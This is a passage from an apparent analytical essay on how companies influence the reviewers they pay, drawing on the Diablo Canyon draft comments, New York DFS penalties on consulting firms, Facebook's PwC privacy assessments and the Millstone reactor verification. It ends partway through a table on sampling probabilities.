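That assumption didn't necessarily make a review lenient, though. One consultant that made it would investigate a group of loans further after finding a single error. Another expected more errors, took a larger sample, and would investigate further only after finding five. Suppose they sampled 100 and 370 loans, respectively, and 1% of all the loans had errors. The first would investigate further about 63% of the time and the second about 31%. If 3% of the loans had errors, both would almost always investigate further. So borrowers with the same problem could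 have had quite different chances of compensation, depending on which consultant their servicer had hired.

The regulators wanted to find as many harmed borrowers as possible, but they had no objective way to tell when a consultant had done enough. GAO suggested that they could have used a random sample of each servicer's loans to estimate how many borrowers were harmed. If the sample implied 10,000 and the consultant had found 2,000, the regulators would know there were more to find. Most consultants took a general sample, but the regulators had not asked for one, and the samples varied too much to serve as a common standard.

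In January 2013 the regulators agreed with 11 of the 14 servicers to stop the reviews and pay borrowers instead. The regulators cited the delay in compensating borrowers, the cost of the reviews and the total compensation they expected the reviews to produce. Servicers then sorted borrowers into categories and paid them without determining whether each one had been harmed.

By the following year the regulators had ended the reviews at all but one of 16 servicers, according to GAO's *Foreclosure Review* (2014). About 4.4 million borrowers were due to share $3.9 billion in cash, an average of less than $900 each. The servicers also had to provide $6 billion in help to prevent foreclosures, such as changes to loan terms.

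GAO found that the regulators had considered the projected cost of finishing the reviews when they negotiated the cash payment. This may have been a sensible way to get money to people sooner, but some borrowers probably received less than they would have after a full review. A press report on a draft of GAO's findings, reposted by the campaign group Better Markets as *GAO* (2014), put the extra cash that a completed review could have produced at $1.5 billion.

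GAO traced the inconsistencies mainly to the regulators' guidance and monitoring, so the episode doesn't prove that the banks bought lenient reviews. The regulators also stopped the work early, so nobody can check a full set of findings against a second review, as the economists did in Gujarat. The stronger lesson is about q, because the regulators couldn't tell whether a consultant had missed large numbers of harmed borrowers, and a lenient consultant would therefore have run little risk of exposure.

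### The case for letting the company pay

Company payment has reasonable arguments behind it besides fairness. If companies didn't pay, a regulator with a tight budget might order fewer reviews. Supporters also argue that reviewers have reputations to protect and risk legal penalties, and that regulators can reject unsuitable candidates. Some company-paid reviewers clearly do useful work. At the 2013 hearing, Stipano credited consultants with correcting management failings, and with thousands of reports of suspicious transactions and hundreds of millions of dollars in restitution to bank customers.

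A reputation for accuracy protects the public only if clients want accuracy, and many plants in Gujarat wanted a cheap passing report. Concern for reputation wasn't enough to keep ordinary auditors honest there. Duflo and colleagues did find some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more even in Gujarat, and they accept that reputation may work better in markets with only a few large firms.

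Reputation also can't discipline reviewers unless their poor work becomes public. Brown told the Senate Banking Committee hearing that the OCC had warned one foreclosure consultant in writing, more than once, about poor work. The firm still hadn't fixed the problems when the settlement came. Stipano declined to name it because the OCC treats such information as confidential and worried that disclosure would make banks less open with examiners. That is a real concern, but future clients and regulators can't avoid a bad reviewer if they don't know which firm it is.

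Legal penalties also do little to deter dishonest reviewers unless somebody repeats enough of their work to make exposure likely. Regulators can penalise consultants to American banks, and Gujarat's regulator could already strike off dishonest auditors. Being struck off would have been a large loss for a small firm, but the regulator rarely had the evidence to do it.

The foreclosure review is the best test of having regulators approve reviewers. Vetting helped at the start, and the dismissal of one consultant suggests that it wasn't a formality. But regulators can't tell from vetting whether a reviewer they approved has done the job well. They need comparable results and some independent measurement to judge that, and in 2011 they hadn't planned for either.

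### Reviewers paid by the hour

A reviewer who charges by the hour can earn more by finding more work. They may add interviews, test systems unrelated to the original problem, or recommend a further phase. The company can find it hard to object, because objecting makes it look as if it has something to hide.

The foreclosure consultants would have earned more as the reviews grew, but much of the considerable growth came from the regulators. They extended the deadline for borrowers' requests three times, and requests rose from over 160,000 in April 2012 to more than 510,000 by the end of the year. They also issued 29 joint pieces of guidance between May 2011 and October 2012, and consultants said that changes forced them to rewrite questions, retrain staff and redo files. One consultant had about 2,600 test questions while another had 16,000. That difference may reflect padding, caution or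 differences between the servicers, and we can't tell which from the numbers alone.

The problem is sharper with corporate monitors, because the prosecutors who receive a monitor's reports don't pay for them. In May 2025 Galeotti, then head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, told prosecutors to impose a monitor only if the benefits outweigh the costs and the burden on the company. Under his policy, the cost should also be proportionate to the seriousness of the crime and to the company's profits, size and current risks. Prosecutors must cap monitors' hourly rates, approve their budgets, and meet the monitor and the company together at least twice a year.

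Budget approval is probably the most useful of these controls. A cap on hourly rates doesn't limit the number of hours, and a monitor can respond by using more junior staff for longer. The monitor has to explain the work in advance to get a budget approved. The regular meetings let the company complain early about wasteful work, though they also give it repeated chances to argue against awkward questions.

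A tight budget brings back the original danger, because if a monitor finds an unexpected problem when the money has nearly run out, the cheapest option is not to pursue it. Prosecutors should therefore be willing to approve more money when a monitor has a specific lead, and should decide on the evidence, without giving the company a veto. In a safety review, missing a fault is also worse than paying for an unnecessary month of work, because the fault can kill people.

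### Which payment remedies work

Pooled funds have the best evidence, because the Gujarat package included one. But the researchers raised the money for that pool themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how well a pool works when companies pay into it and lobby over how it is run. The package cost roughly $1,300 per plant, and the researchers tentatively put the benefits at $7,300. They warned that the figures rested on strong assumptions, and that over a longer period the people who repeated the measurements might start colluding with auditors.

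A permanent pool makes the most sense when many companies need similar reviews every year. For a single review, the company could deposit the whole budget with the regulator or a trustee at the start, so that it can't withhold payment after seeing a draft it dislikes. Some reviewers avoid the problem by refusing payment. For example, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, doesn't accept payment from AI developers.

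If reviewers are paid from a pool, they should also be assigned independently of the company. If the company still chooses the reviewer, a reputation for leniency helps reviewers win work even when someone else pays them. If a regulator runs the pool, it should assign reviewers at random from a list of qualified firms, because it has its own interests.

Fee caps mainly prevent overcharging. They do little to prevent leniency, and a cap that is too low can increase it, because a reviewer who can't afford to do the tests is more likely to make up the results. Ordinary audits in Gujarat were already cheap. Under the reformed system, the average fee nearly doubled and reports were much more accurate, but auditors' work was also checked, so the higher fee may not explain all of the improvement. Regulators should estimate the cost of the necessary work and use it to set both a minimum and a maximum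 budget.

Limits on later work for the same client target B directly. In 2023 the Justice Department's Criminal Division extended its ban on companies hiring their former monitors from two years to at least three. This complements the OCC's practice of looking at a consultant's past work for a bank, since the prospect of future work can also influence a reviewer. A limit should cover the reviewer's whole firm, or the company can reward the reviewer by giving work to a colleague. It can't stop other companies from hiring a reviewer they have heard is lenient, and in a small specialist field it may deter some of the best candidates.

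The evidence for using rotation alone is poor. Gujarat's three-year limit applied to the ordinary audits, and about 29% of their readings still falsely showed compliance. A plant that lost one lenient auditor could hire another. In complicated organisations, a new reviewer may also need months to understand the systems, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year in such cases. Rotation should work better if someone other than the company picks the successor and the successor has to repeat part of the previous reviewer's work.

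## Who controls the evidence and the draft report

Even if a regulator assigns the reviewer and a common fund pays the fee, the company's managers know which records exist and employ most of the witnesses. They also often read the report before anyone outside the company.

### How managers can steer a reviewer

The simplest way for management to control the evidence is to choose which documents the reviewer sees. Suppose a company has 1,000 repair records and 5% of them show a botched repair. A reviewer who draws 60 at random has about a 95% chance of getting at least one of these. A reviewer who accepts 60 from a manager may get none, even if all 60 are genuine. It is safer for the reviewer to ask for the full index and pick from it. Asking for originals instead of summaries also helps, as the NRA eventually did with the contractor's reports at Hamaoka.

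Managers can also send someone to sit in on interviews. The company may have a decent reason, such as wanting to know what its staff are alleging. But an employee asked whether supervisors punish people who complain will probably answer more guardedly while the company's lawyer takes notes. The employee's own lawyer or union representative is much less of a problem, because that person is there to protect the employee.

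Legal privilege lets a company keep confidential what it tells its lawyers in order to get advice. Lawyers often run internal investigations, so the frankest account of what went wrong may be privileged. A company may have a reason other than hiding a scandal for withholding that account from a reviewer. In American courts, giving a privileged document to an outsider can end the company's right to withhold it from everyone else, including people suing over the same accident. Privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, though, so the reviewer can still ask the engineers what happened.

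Delay is harder to prove than refusal. If a reviewer has three months and the important files arrive in week ten, the report will rest mostly on what came earlier. Before publication, the company redacts passages on grounds of security, privacy or trade secrets. Some redaction is necessary, since nobody should publish the details of a reactor's defences, but readers can't tell whether a black bar covers a password or a bad test result.

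Comments on drafts are the hardest to police because reviewers make mistakes, and the company's engineers are often best able to spot them. A useful test is whether a record could settle the point. If managers say the draft has a wrong date or overlooks a test, they can produce the document and the reviewer can check it. If they say a finding is too harsh, or that the regulator might misread it, they are asking for a different judgement. Some comments fall in between, because a sentence can be accurate but misleading on its own. The reviewer should then keep the sentence and add the missing context.

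### The undisclosed drafts at Diablo Canyon

On 22 September 1981 the NRC licensed Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) to load fuel at Unit 1 of its new Diablo Canyon plant, on the Californian coast, and to test the unit at up to 5% of full power. Six days later PG&E reported a mistake in the earthquake design. The plant's two units had mirror-image layouts, and PG&E had given its seismic consultant, URS/Blume, a diagram of the wrong unit. According to *Design Verification Program*, the plan for the first phase of the later review, the error led engineers to misapply the floor response spectra, curves that show how strongly an earthquake would shake equipment on a given floor, depending on the equipment's natural frequency. Some pipes and supports might therefore have been too weak for their actual position.

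PG&E asked Robert Cloud, an engineering consultant, to look for other errors, at first under only an oral agreement. Cloud presented his plan to NRC staff on 9 October, and a lawyer for groups opposing the licence asked for an independent audit. Harold Denton, the NRC's head of reactor regulation, replied that he assumed Cloud's work was an independent audit.

The NRC's *Special Investigation* (1982) reconstructed what happened next from the sworn testimony of 25 people. Cloud sent PG&E a first draft on 21 October. PG&E made five numbered copies and asked staff for comments by the following day. A second draft arrived on 26 October and a third on 6 November, and PG&E's engineers commented on both. PG&E sent the fourth version to the NRC on 18 November.

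PG&E and Cloud had met NRC staff on 3 November, after the second draft. Denton asked whether the NRC would get the same reports Cloud gave the company. George Maneatis, a senior vice president, answered that the NRC had just got one. He later testified that he meant Cloud's oral presentation that day. An NRC official asked when the short-term report would arrive, and PG&E's outside lawyer, Bruce Norton, said, "We don't have it either." Denton asked how the company would handle comments "on this draft" and preserve Cloud's independence. Norton said he resented the implication that Cloud wasn't independent, and offered to give the NRC the report first.

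Cloud and six PG&E employees in the room knew about the drafts, but none of them corrected Norton. Two of the employees recognised that he had said something misleading. On the flight home, James Rocca, who administered Cloud's contract, mentioned it to a colleague, who said he didn't think the NRC had been misled. John Hoch, the manager of nuclear projects, assumed somebody else would speak up if the statement was wrong.

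Norton himself hadn't known. PG&E waived its legal privilege so that he could testify, as Furbush (1982), the company's general counsel, wrote in a letter to the NRC. Investigators therefore learned that Norton had asked his client before the meeting whether the report was ready, and that someone had told him it would take another week or two. Without the waiver, they might not have been able to tell whether Norton had been uninformed or dishonest.

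On 19 November the Commission, the NRC's five-member governing body, suspended the licence. PG&E had to arrange an independent check of the design, and the NRC had to approve the detailed plan and the companies that would carry it out. The NRC still believed that Cloud's report had come to it without passing through PG&E's engineers.

Two members of Congress corrected that belief. Morris Udall told the NRC in late November that an earlier draft existed. On 1 December PG&E handed over a copy of the first draft without mentioning the others. On 10 December Leon Panetta told the NRC that PG&E had commented on the draft. His office had received the material from Udall's staff, according to an NRC transcript. In the NRC's transcript of a closed meeting, *Discussion of Region V Report on Diablo Canyon* (1982), regional administrator Robert Engelken said he thought PG&E should have told the NRC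 about the drafts. Under questioning, he conceded that his office hadn't complained to the company when it first found out.

### What PG&E's comments changed

Donald Brand, PG&E's vice president for engineering, testified that he had told senior engineers not to edit or "wordsmith" the drafts. The NRC couldn't establish whether his instruction reached the people who wrote the comments. Most of them said they were only checking accuracy and completeness, but investigators found that some comments were meant to make particular statements less critical of PG&E.

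One engineer, Kahler, defended his comments with an example. The draft stated on one page that Cloud's team had found no design information passed to equipment suppliers. The next page explained that PG&E had tested the only relevant item, a saltwater pump, itself, so there was nothing to pass on. Kahler thought someone could quote the first passage out of context and make it look damaging. His complaint about the order of the report was reasonable, and Cloud could have addressed it by moving two sentences closer together.

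All five of Cloud's staff denied being under pressure to accept comments. One of them, Motiwalla, had left the firm and moved to New York State, where an investigator interviewed him separately. He said that some comments were really requests for changes, but that none had influenced his findings.

The NRC then examined the drafts. *Special Inspection of "Preliminary Report, Seismic Reverification Program" at Diablo Canyon* (NUREG-0862), by Fair, Faulkenberry and colleagues, reported the results. According to Furbush's summary, investigators examined several hundred revisions and found two that Cloud's data did not justify, and Cloud's firm disputed both. This is the company's account, and the company had good reason to present the result favourably. Udall and another congressman, Richard Ottinger, questioned whether the inspection had been adequate, which led to an internal NRC review.

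If the count is right, the engineers mostly did what they said they were doing. But the investigators were asking whether Cloud's data justified each change, and the same data can justify more than one wording of a finding. Suppose a draft calls controls "weak" and the final version calls them "informal". Both words may fit the evidence, but only "weak" will worry a regulator. Victor Gilinsky, one of the five commissioners, made a similar point in *Additional Views of Commissioner Gilinsky Regarding Pacific Gas and Electric's Material False Statement* (1982). He argued that the drafts were more significant than the final report because drafting determines what gets emphasis.

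The Commission cited PG&E for a material false statement, not for commenting on drafts. It voted three to two for the citation and three to two against a fine (Chilk, 1982, *Staff Requirements*). According to the citation, staff would have asked for the drafts and the company's comments to judge Cloud's independence.

Furbush replied that nobody had asked for existing drafts, that PG&E had offered to send future ones to both sides at once, and that auditors of every kind show drafts to the people they audit. He was largely right about the last point. Cloud's firm and PG&E had both worked that way for years, and the NRC had not told them to do otherwise. His claim that nobody had asked for existing drafts is weaker, because Denton did ask at the meeting about comments on "this draft", and the employees who knew the answer had two weeks to correct what was said there before the report arrived.

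### The NRC's new rules for drafts and conversations

On 22 February 1982 the NRC's chairman, Nunzio Palladino, sent a Senate subcommittee the standards for choosing a new reviewer. Palladino (1982), in *Criteria for Selection of Independent Auditor*, ranked competence first. He defined independence as the ability to give an objective technical judgement on merit alone. Reviewers could not have had any direct part in the work at Diablo Canyon that they would be checking. The NRC would also consider whether they had:

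- done similar seismic work for PG&E;
- been employees of PG&E;
- held significant amounts of its stock;
- lived with someone who worked there, or had relatives in its management.

The criteria allowed the consultant to accept comments on drafts if there was an auditable record of every comment, any resulting change and the reason for it. Otherwise, the consultant had to issue only a final report, without showing it to PG&E first. In both cases the NRC, not the company, would distribute the report to everyone in the licensing case.

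Gilinsky wanted the NRC to treat Cloud's report as PG&E's own and find another reviewer. The Commission decided on 4 March that it wanted a contractor with little previous involvement with PG&E and a large staff experienced in plant design, according to an NRC letter. PG&E proposed Teledyne Engineering Services, according to the NRC. Teledyne took over management of the programme, but Cloud's firm kept doing seismic work as its subcontractor.

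PG&E could still comment, and now did so openly. R. F. Reedy, another consultant, sent the NRC an audit of the company's old quality controls. PG&E then objected in a letter to the NRC, with copies to Teledyne and Reedy (Crane, 1982, *Comments on the R. F. Reedy, Inc., Quality Assurance Audit Report*), so anyone could compare its objections with the audit.

That left telephone calls and meetings. In September the NRC (1982) sent Teledyne detailed rules:

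- Teledyne could ask PG&E for information or call a meeting whenever it needed to, but had to document its requests and the replies.
- If Teledyne gave PG&E substantive information about the review by telephone, it had to send a written summary to everyone, including the governor of California and the plant's opponents. They also got copies of letters and notice of meetings, though they couldn't delay a meeting by being unable to attend.
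- PG&E had to put anything beyond a simple clarification in writing or request a meeting, which Teledyne could refuse.
- Every two weeks Teledyne had to circulate a list of the meetings and site visits it expected.
- NRC staff had to document their own contacts with Teledyne.

Teledyne agreed to revise its procedures to match, as the NRC recorded in October. The rules protected Teledyne's independence and also its access to evidence, because it could ask questions without waiting for the other parties. But they exempted conversations about the money and administration of the contract, in which a company can also put pressure on a reviewer. A filing in the NRC's records on Comanche Peak, a plant in Texas, quotes a licensing board that wanted no undocumented oral discussions of findings between the company and its reviewer.

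The review at Diablo Canyon had two parts, and the communication rules applied to only one. According to the NRC, Teledyne's team checked selected areas of the seismic design, while PG&E, with help from the engineering firm Bechtel, checked all the safety-related structures and equipment and made the modifications. In March 1984 an NRC official found that PG&E had made another material false statement by failing to report an audit. Even good records of comments on a report do not reveal a document that the company never mentions. The NRC fully restored the low-power licence in April, and in August the NRC (1984) authorised full power.

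### Three consultants in New York

The New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS), which supervises state-licensed banks, later found more serious changes to consultants' reports. All three cases involved work on international payments, which banks were supposed to check for money laundering or breaches of American sanctions.

| Consultant and bank | What changed in the reports | Outcome |
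|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, for Standard Chartered (2013) | Deloitte removed a recommendation about how banks could misuse a type of payment message to evade money-laundering controls | $10 million and a one-year suspension from new consulting at banks DFS supervised |
| PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), for Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ (2014) | PwC removed a warning that it would have done the review differently if it had known of the bank's instructions to strip identifying details from payments | $25 million and a two-year suspension |
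| Promontory, for Standard Chartered (2015) | Promontory softened language and left out terms that might have alarmed regulators | $15 million and six months without new work that required confidential DFS information |

Deloitte was reviewing Standard Chartered's payments under a 2004 agreement between the bank and its regulators. The bank asked Deloitte to remove a recommendation from its report, and a Deloitte partner described the result in an email as a "watered-down version". Deloitte had also given Standard Chartered confidential reports about other banks. New York's Department of Financial Services did not find that Deloitte had knowingly helped anyone launder money.

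PwC's change was the worst of the three. Its staff had discovered that the Japanese bank told employees to leave out details that would link payments to sanctioned countries, and PwC was searching the payment records for those details. In an early draft, PwC wrote that it would have used a different approach if it had known about the instructions at the start. After the bank and its lawyers objected, PwC stated in the final report that the instructions had not affected the completeness of the data and that its method was appropriate.

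The bank paid $250 million to settle with DFS in 2013, before DFS understood what had happened to the report. It paid another $315 million in 2014, after DFS concluded that the bank had misled regulators and pressed PwC to change the text.

Promontory's case was more about tone. DFS found many small edits, some requested by the bank or its lawyers and others made on Promontory's own initiative. Promontory at first disputed the findings, then made a fairly limited admission in the settlement that some of its work had not met the department's current requirements. A record of the company's comments would have made PwC's reversal obvious, but a regulator needs the successive drafts to catch changes like those Promontory made without being asked.

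DFS also said Promontory had earned about $54.5 million from the work, more than three times the penalty, so the suspensions may have been the stronger deterrent. These cases also took a long time to surface. Deloitte's change dated from 2005 and PwC's from 2008, and DFS had to reconstruct both from old drafts and emails.

After the Deloitte case, DFS set standards requiring consultants to exercise their own judgement, stay in contact with the regulator during the work, and tell it about any unresolved disagreements with the bank over the scope of a review. The NRC had given Teledyne similar terms three decades earlier.

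### How Facebook kept passing its privacy assessments

If a company defines what its reviewer checks, the reviewer can miss a problem even when nobody disputes the draft. Facebook settled with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection regulator, over claims that it had misled users about privacy. The resulting 2012 order required a privacy programme and an outside assessment every two years for 20 years. Facebook hired PwC, which passed the programme in 2013, 2015 and 2017.

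An academic named Aleksandr Kogan used a personality quiz app to collect data from Facebook. About 300,000 people installed it, but Facebook's rules at the time also let apps take information about users' friends, so he may have collected data on up to 87 million people. He passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook learned of this from a newspaper in December 2015, during the period that PwC's third assessment covered. That assessment found the controls effective enough to give reasonable assurance that Facebook was protecting users' privacy. The public scandal came a year after the assessment, in March 2018.

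PwC checked whether Facebook's programme worked as Facebook had designed and described it. Letting an app collect data about its users' friends did not break the programme, because Facebook had chosen to allow it. The company then relied largely on developers' promises not to sell or share the data. An assessor could confirm that the promises existed and that Facebook had a process for enforcing them, and still not know where the data had gone.

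Megan Gray, a lawyer who had worked at the FTC, argued in 2018 that such assessments are closer to attestations than to audits. In an attestation, management makes a claim about its controls and an accountant gives an opinion on that claim. PwC's reports took this form, giving an opinion on Facebook's own assertion. PwC ran tests, but the published copies were so heavily redacted that outsiders couldn't tell how many tests went beyond questioning staff and reading policies.

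One redaction hid a bad result from the public. In 2013 PwC looked at Facebook's data-sharing with Microsoft and the maker of BlackBerry phones, and found only limited evidence that Facebook checked whether these partners followed its rules. The programme still passed. The public learned of the passage only in 2018, from a letter that Facebook had written to Senator Ron Wyden. The redaction explains why researchers and journalists, who might have pressed the point, didn't know about it, but not why the FTC, which had the full report, didn't act sooner.

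In 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion and imposed a new order, which a court approved the following year. The assessor must now gather facts, take samples and run tests independently, and can't rely primarily on what management asserts. Facebook must not mislead the assessor. The FTC approves the choice of assessor, who reports every quarter to a committee of independent directors. The assessor can't withhold working papers from the FTC by claiming privilege or confidentiality.

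In May 2023 the FTC said that the new assessor's first report had identified gaps and weaknesses serious enough to pose substantial risks to the public. Facebook's parent, Meta, rejected the FTC's wider accusations. Three passes from PwC followed by a list of weaknesses from the new assessor is what one would expect if PwC's assessments hadn't been demanding enough. But the comparison isn't a clean test of the new terms, because the firm, the order and the political pressure had all changed.

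### When the regulator leans on the assessor

Twitter made the opposite complaint. In 2022 it had agreed to a stronger FTC order and a $150 million penalty for targeting ads with phone numbers that people had provided for security. Ernst & Young became its assessor that year. Elon Musk bought the company in October and dismissed much of its staff, and Ernst & Young withdrew in February 2023 without completing an assessment.

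That June, David Roque, a partner at the firm, testified about his dealings with FTC staff. He said he had felt as if the agency was trying to influence the outcome before the work began, and that its staff seemed to expect a negative report. In July, Twitter, by then called X, cited the testimony in asking a federal court to end or change the order and to stop the FTC from questioning Musk under oath.

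The government denied that its staff had dictated any findings. It argued that they had good reason to insist on a rigorous assessment after so many people responsible for privacy and security had left. Both accounts could be true, because an official may only mean to warn an assessor against a lenient review while the assessor hears an instruction to find fault.

Judge Thomas Hixson refused X's requests in November 2023. He concluded that the order was the FTC's own administrative order and that the court lacked the power to rewrite it as X wanted. He therefore did not rule on whether the FTC had pressured Ernst & Young.

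A reviewer who finds fault to please the regulator is no more useful than one who approves everything to please the client. The company may spend money on the wrong repairs, and it can dismiss real findings as political. The 1982 rule requiring NRC staff to document their contacts with Teledyne would have helped here, because a judge or inspector general could have read a record of the calls.

### Contract terms that protect the evidence and the draft

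The contract should require the reviewer to send every draft to the regulator and the company at the same time. PG&E offered to do this in November 1981, but only after it had read two drafts. Companies may object that the regulator will see mistakes before anyone can correct them. The parties can reduce this drawback by marking drafts as provisional and agreeing that the regulator won't act on a draft alone unless there is an immediate danger.

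The reviewer should also keep a log of comments that records who asked for what, what changed and why, as Palladino required. The log should include telephone calls and comments from the regulator. Comments on facts should be supported by a document. If managers disagree with a conclusion, they can write a response to be published alongside the report, but the reviewer's words stay as they are.

The reviewer needs access to the full index of documents and the right to choose from it. If the company withholds documents as privileged, it should list each one with its date, its author and the reason for withholding it, and offer the underlying facts in another form where it can. The company should have a deadline for producing records, and each day it is late should extend the reviewer's own deadline by a day. The reviewer would also need enough money to keep working during the extension.

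Interviews should be private unless the employee wants a companion. The company shouldn't choose that companion or receive notes that identify who said what. The reviewer should also be free to approach former employees, who have less to fear. These measures can't guarantee anonymity in a small team, where managers may recognise a complaint from its details.

Confidentiality clauses need an explicit exception for regulators. Cloud's written contract barred him from disclosing information to third parties without PG&E's permission. Maneatis told the NRC that this was standard wording and would never prevent disclosure to a regulator. He may well have been right, but a consultant worried about losing a client shouldn't have to guess whether the clause covers regulators.

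The reviewer should have the right to state publicly that the company withheld something, even when the withheld material has to stay secret. The company should propose redactions and give a reason for each, and the regulator should receive the full report and decide which redactions are justified. The published version can omit security details and personal data, but it should keep any statement that a control failed its test.

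## How repairs are checked: the Millstone nuclear plant

The outside reviews at the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut had many of these protections. The reviewers reported to the company and its regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), at the same time, and NRC staff listened in on their technical discussions with the company. Even with good access, the reviewers couldn't inspect every valve, cable and calculation in the plant, so they had to choose what to check, and the NRC had to decide how much a clean result would prove.

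### Why the NRC ordered two reviews

Millstone had three reactors, all run by a subsidiary of Northeast Utilities. In August 1995 George Galatis, an engineer at the company, and a campaign group petitioned the NRC to shut Unit 1 because of how the company refuelled it. Staff had been moving all the fuel into the storage pool sooner after a shutdown than the plant's safety analysis allowed, when the fuel still gave off more heat than the analysis assumed. Unit 1 stopped for refuelling that November. The company shut Units 2 and 3 early in 1996 after finding safety equipment that did not meet NRC rules or might fail in an accident.

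An NRC order of 14 August 1996 lists many departures from the licensed design. At Units 2 and 3, staff had left plastic shipping plugs in measuring instruments, although the manufacturer had instructed users to replace them with steel ones. At Unit 2, somebody had extended a pipe outdoors without documenting the change. The pipe froze and disabled both halves of a cooling-water system. Two of Unit 3's faults dated from its first days of operation, ten years earlier. In 1991, the company's own task forces had pointed out weaknesses in its oversight, but the company had not corrected them effectively. The NRC therefore decided that it couldn't rely on the company's repair programme alone.

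The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017) reports that investigators for the owner, an outside contractor and the NRC all concluded that the problems had built up because workers were afraid to report them. NRC investigators recorded one case in which an employee wrote to a senior manager that the company's answers about spent fuel weren't good enough, and later took the matter to the NRC.

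In June 1996 the NRC put Millstone in a category of plants that could restart only with the commissioners' approval. It also made the outside reviewers' work a condition of restart, though the reviewers couldn't keep a reactor shut themselves.

### Choosing the reviewers and the systems

The August order set up an Independent Corrective Action Verification Program. The company was already searching for departures from the licensed design, and eventually spent about 700,000 hours on the search at Unit 3 alone. The outside reviewers took a few systems, searched them again in more detail and counted the departures the company had missed. The order required the company to finish its search first, because an earlier count would have included departures the company might still have found itself.

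*Remaining Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station, Unit 3* (Callan, 1998), the NRC staff's case for restart, describes how the agency approved the reviewer. The company proposed Sargent & Lundy, an engineering firm in Chicago, in December 1996. NRC staff interviewed every specialist on the team and checked for financial ties to the company and earlier work on Unit 3, much as the agency had done at Diablo Canyon. Sargent & Lundy couldn't seek new work at any Northeast Utilities plant until a year after the review. The company chose another engineering firm, Parsons, for Unit 2, and the NRC approved it in the same way.

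Local people objected that the company was choosing and paying a firm that earned much of its income from the nuclear industry. NRC staff accepted that such ties could compromise a reviewer, but they needed people who understood reactors, and nearly all of them have worked for the industry.

Residents also worried that the company would learn in advance which systems the reviewers would check. The plan for overseeing the repairs, *Millstone Restart Review Process* (Taylor, 1997), addressed this by offering to let the Nuclear Energy Advisory Council (NEAC), a body set up by the state, choose some of the systems.

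Unit 3 had 88 systems that mattered for safety or risk. NRC staff picked four, giving most weight to the risk if a system failed. They also considered each system's complexity, its past problems and how often the company had modified it. NEAC approved a list of nine groups containing another 24 systems. On the evening of 17 July 1997, members of the public drew two of the groups at random, which added 11 systems covering the emergency diesel generators and parts of the ventilation. The company had told the NRC that day that its search of all 88 systems was complete, so the draw couldn't have led it to give the 11 extra attention during the search.

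The NRC's own choices were less secure, because its staff had sent the names of those four systems to Sargent & Lundy six weeks earlier. By then, Millstone's operator had finished searching about half the systems. If the four weren't among them, a leak of the names could have helped the operator.

### Following one system from the documents to the equipment

Engineers call this kind of check a vertical slice because it follows one system down from its design documents to the installed equipment. An emergency diesel generator, for example, has to power the safety pumps if the plant loses outside electricity. The reviewers start with the licence documents and the accident analysis, which set out what the generator must do. They redo or check the calculations for its load, fuel and cables, then compare the drawings and parts specifications with those calculations. Next they walk through the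 plant to see whether the equipment matches the drawings. Finally, they read the test records, training material and procedures to check whether staff run and maintain the generator as the designers assumed.

Many faults show up only when someone compares two of these steps. For example, the drawing of the pipe that froze at Unit 2 may have been sound, but the pipe no longer matched it.

Because every system connects to others, Sargent & Lundy had to set boundaries for its review. For pipework, it stopped at the first isolation valve in the neighbouring system and the first support beyond that valve. The 15 systems it reviewed connected with 51 others, which it examined only as far as necessary. The team still checked about 1,500 calculations, 2,600 drawings, 690 procedures and 2,520 components. About 100 reviewers spent some 160,000 hours on Unit 3 over a year.

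A vertical slice reveals little about the systems outside it, so the reviewers added two broader checks. They checked the most important characteristics, such as pump flows and valve movements, of 22 systems that would respond to the accidents the plant had to withstand. They also examined 11 of the procedures staff used to make changes at the plant, and about 300 changes made under them since the reactor opened. They chose those changes from systems they weren't examining in depth.

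### Grading and answering the discrepancies

When a reviewer thought something was wrong, they wrote a discrepancy report. The NRC and the company received it at the same time, and Sargent & Lundy put it on a public website two working days later. The company had to answer every valid report, and its answers went on the website too. If the reviewers and the company couldn't agree about a fault, its seriousness or the repair, the NRC decided.

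By 21 May 1998, Sargent & Lundy had issued 1,100 discrepancy reports and had itself marked 126 of them invalid. The company persuaded Sargent & Lundy that 241 of the other 974 weren't discrepancies and that 98 described problems the company had already found. Both sides agreed that 595 were new discrepancies, and 40 reports were still open.

The NRC defined four levels of seriousness. The most serious levels depend on reactors having duplicate sets of safety equipment, called trains, so that one can fail without disabling the system. *Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station, Unit 2* (Travers, 1999) gives the counts for Unit 2 and the final Level 3 count for Unit 3.

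| Level | What was wrong | Unit 3 | Unit 2 | The NRC's likely response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The whole system couldn't do its job | 0 | 0 | Add more systems to the review |
| 2 | One train couldn't do its job | 0 | 0 | Look for similar faults in other systems |
| 3 | The system departed from its licensed design but would still work | 22 | 75 | Widen the review if repairs were ineffective or a pattern went uncorrected |
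| 4 | Minor errors, such as slips in arithmetic or mismatched documents | 580 (by 21 May 1998) | 521 | Widen the review only if an uncorrected pattern cast doubt on the design |

The Level 3 reports at Unit 3 covered topics such as the normal position of a drain valve, the route of a cable and a calculation about flying fan blades. Level 4 errors were too small for an ordinary NRC inspection report, but recording them showed that about 40% were in calculations. Sargent & Lundy concluded that the company's engineers weren't checking their calculations carefully enough. The company had only looked at whether the inputs, methods and results were reasonable, while the reviewers went through each calculation line by line.

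A reviewer who wants to please the client can record every fault and grade them all as minor, so someone has to check the grades. NRC staff questioned some of Sargent & Lundy's early grades and told it to reconsider them. They also made it reissue some reports it had dismissed as invalid. Later they inspected about 70 of the Level 4 reports and agreed with the original grades, although the company had moved one report up to Level 3.

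Residents wanted fixed rules that would automatically widen the review after certain discoveries. NRC staff refused, saying design reviews are too complicated for that, and in January 1998 sent the company the likely responses in the table. Their reasoning has some merit, since a single odd fault may not be a sign of problems in other systems. But the refusal left the decision to officials who knew that a wider review would delay the restart, and they never formally widened either review.

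### What a clean sample proves

Neither team found a Level 1 or Level 2 fault. How reassuring that is depends on how many items they checked and how they chose them.

Suppose a share p of a plant's components is faulty and a reviewer picks n of them at random. Each pick has a probability of 1 − p of being sound, so the probability that the reviewer finds no faults at all is

(1 − p)^n

With 60 picks, the reviewer would miss the problem this often:

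| Share of components with the fault | Chance that 60 random picks all look fine |
|---|---|
| 1% | 55% |
| 2% | 30% |
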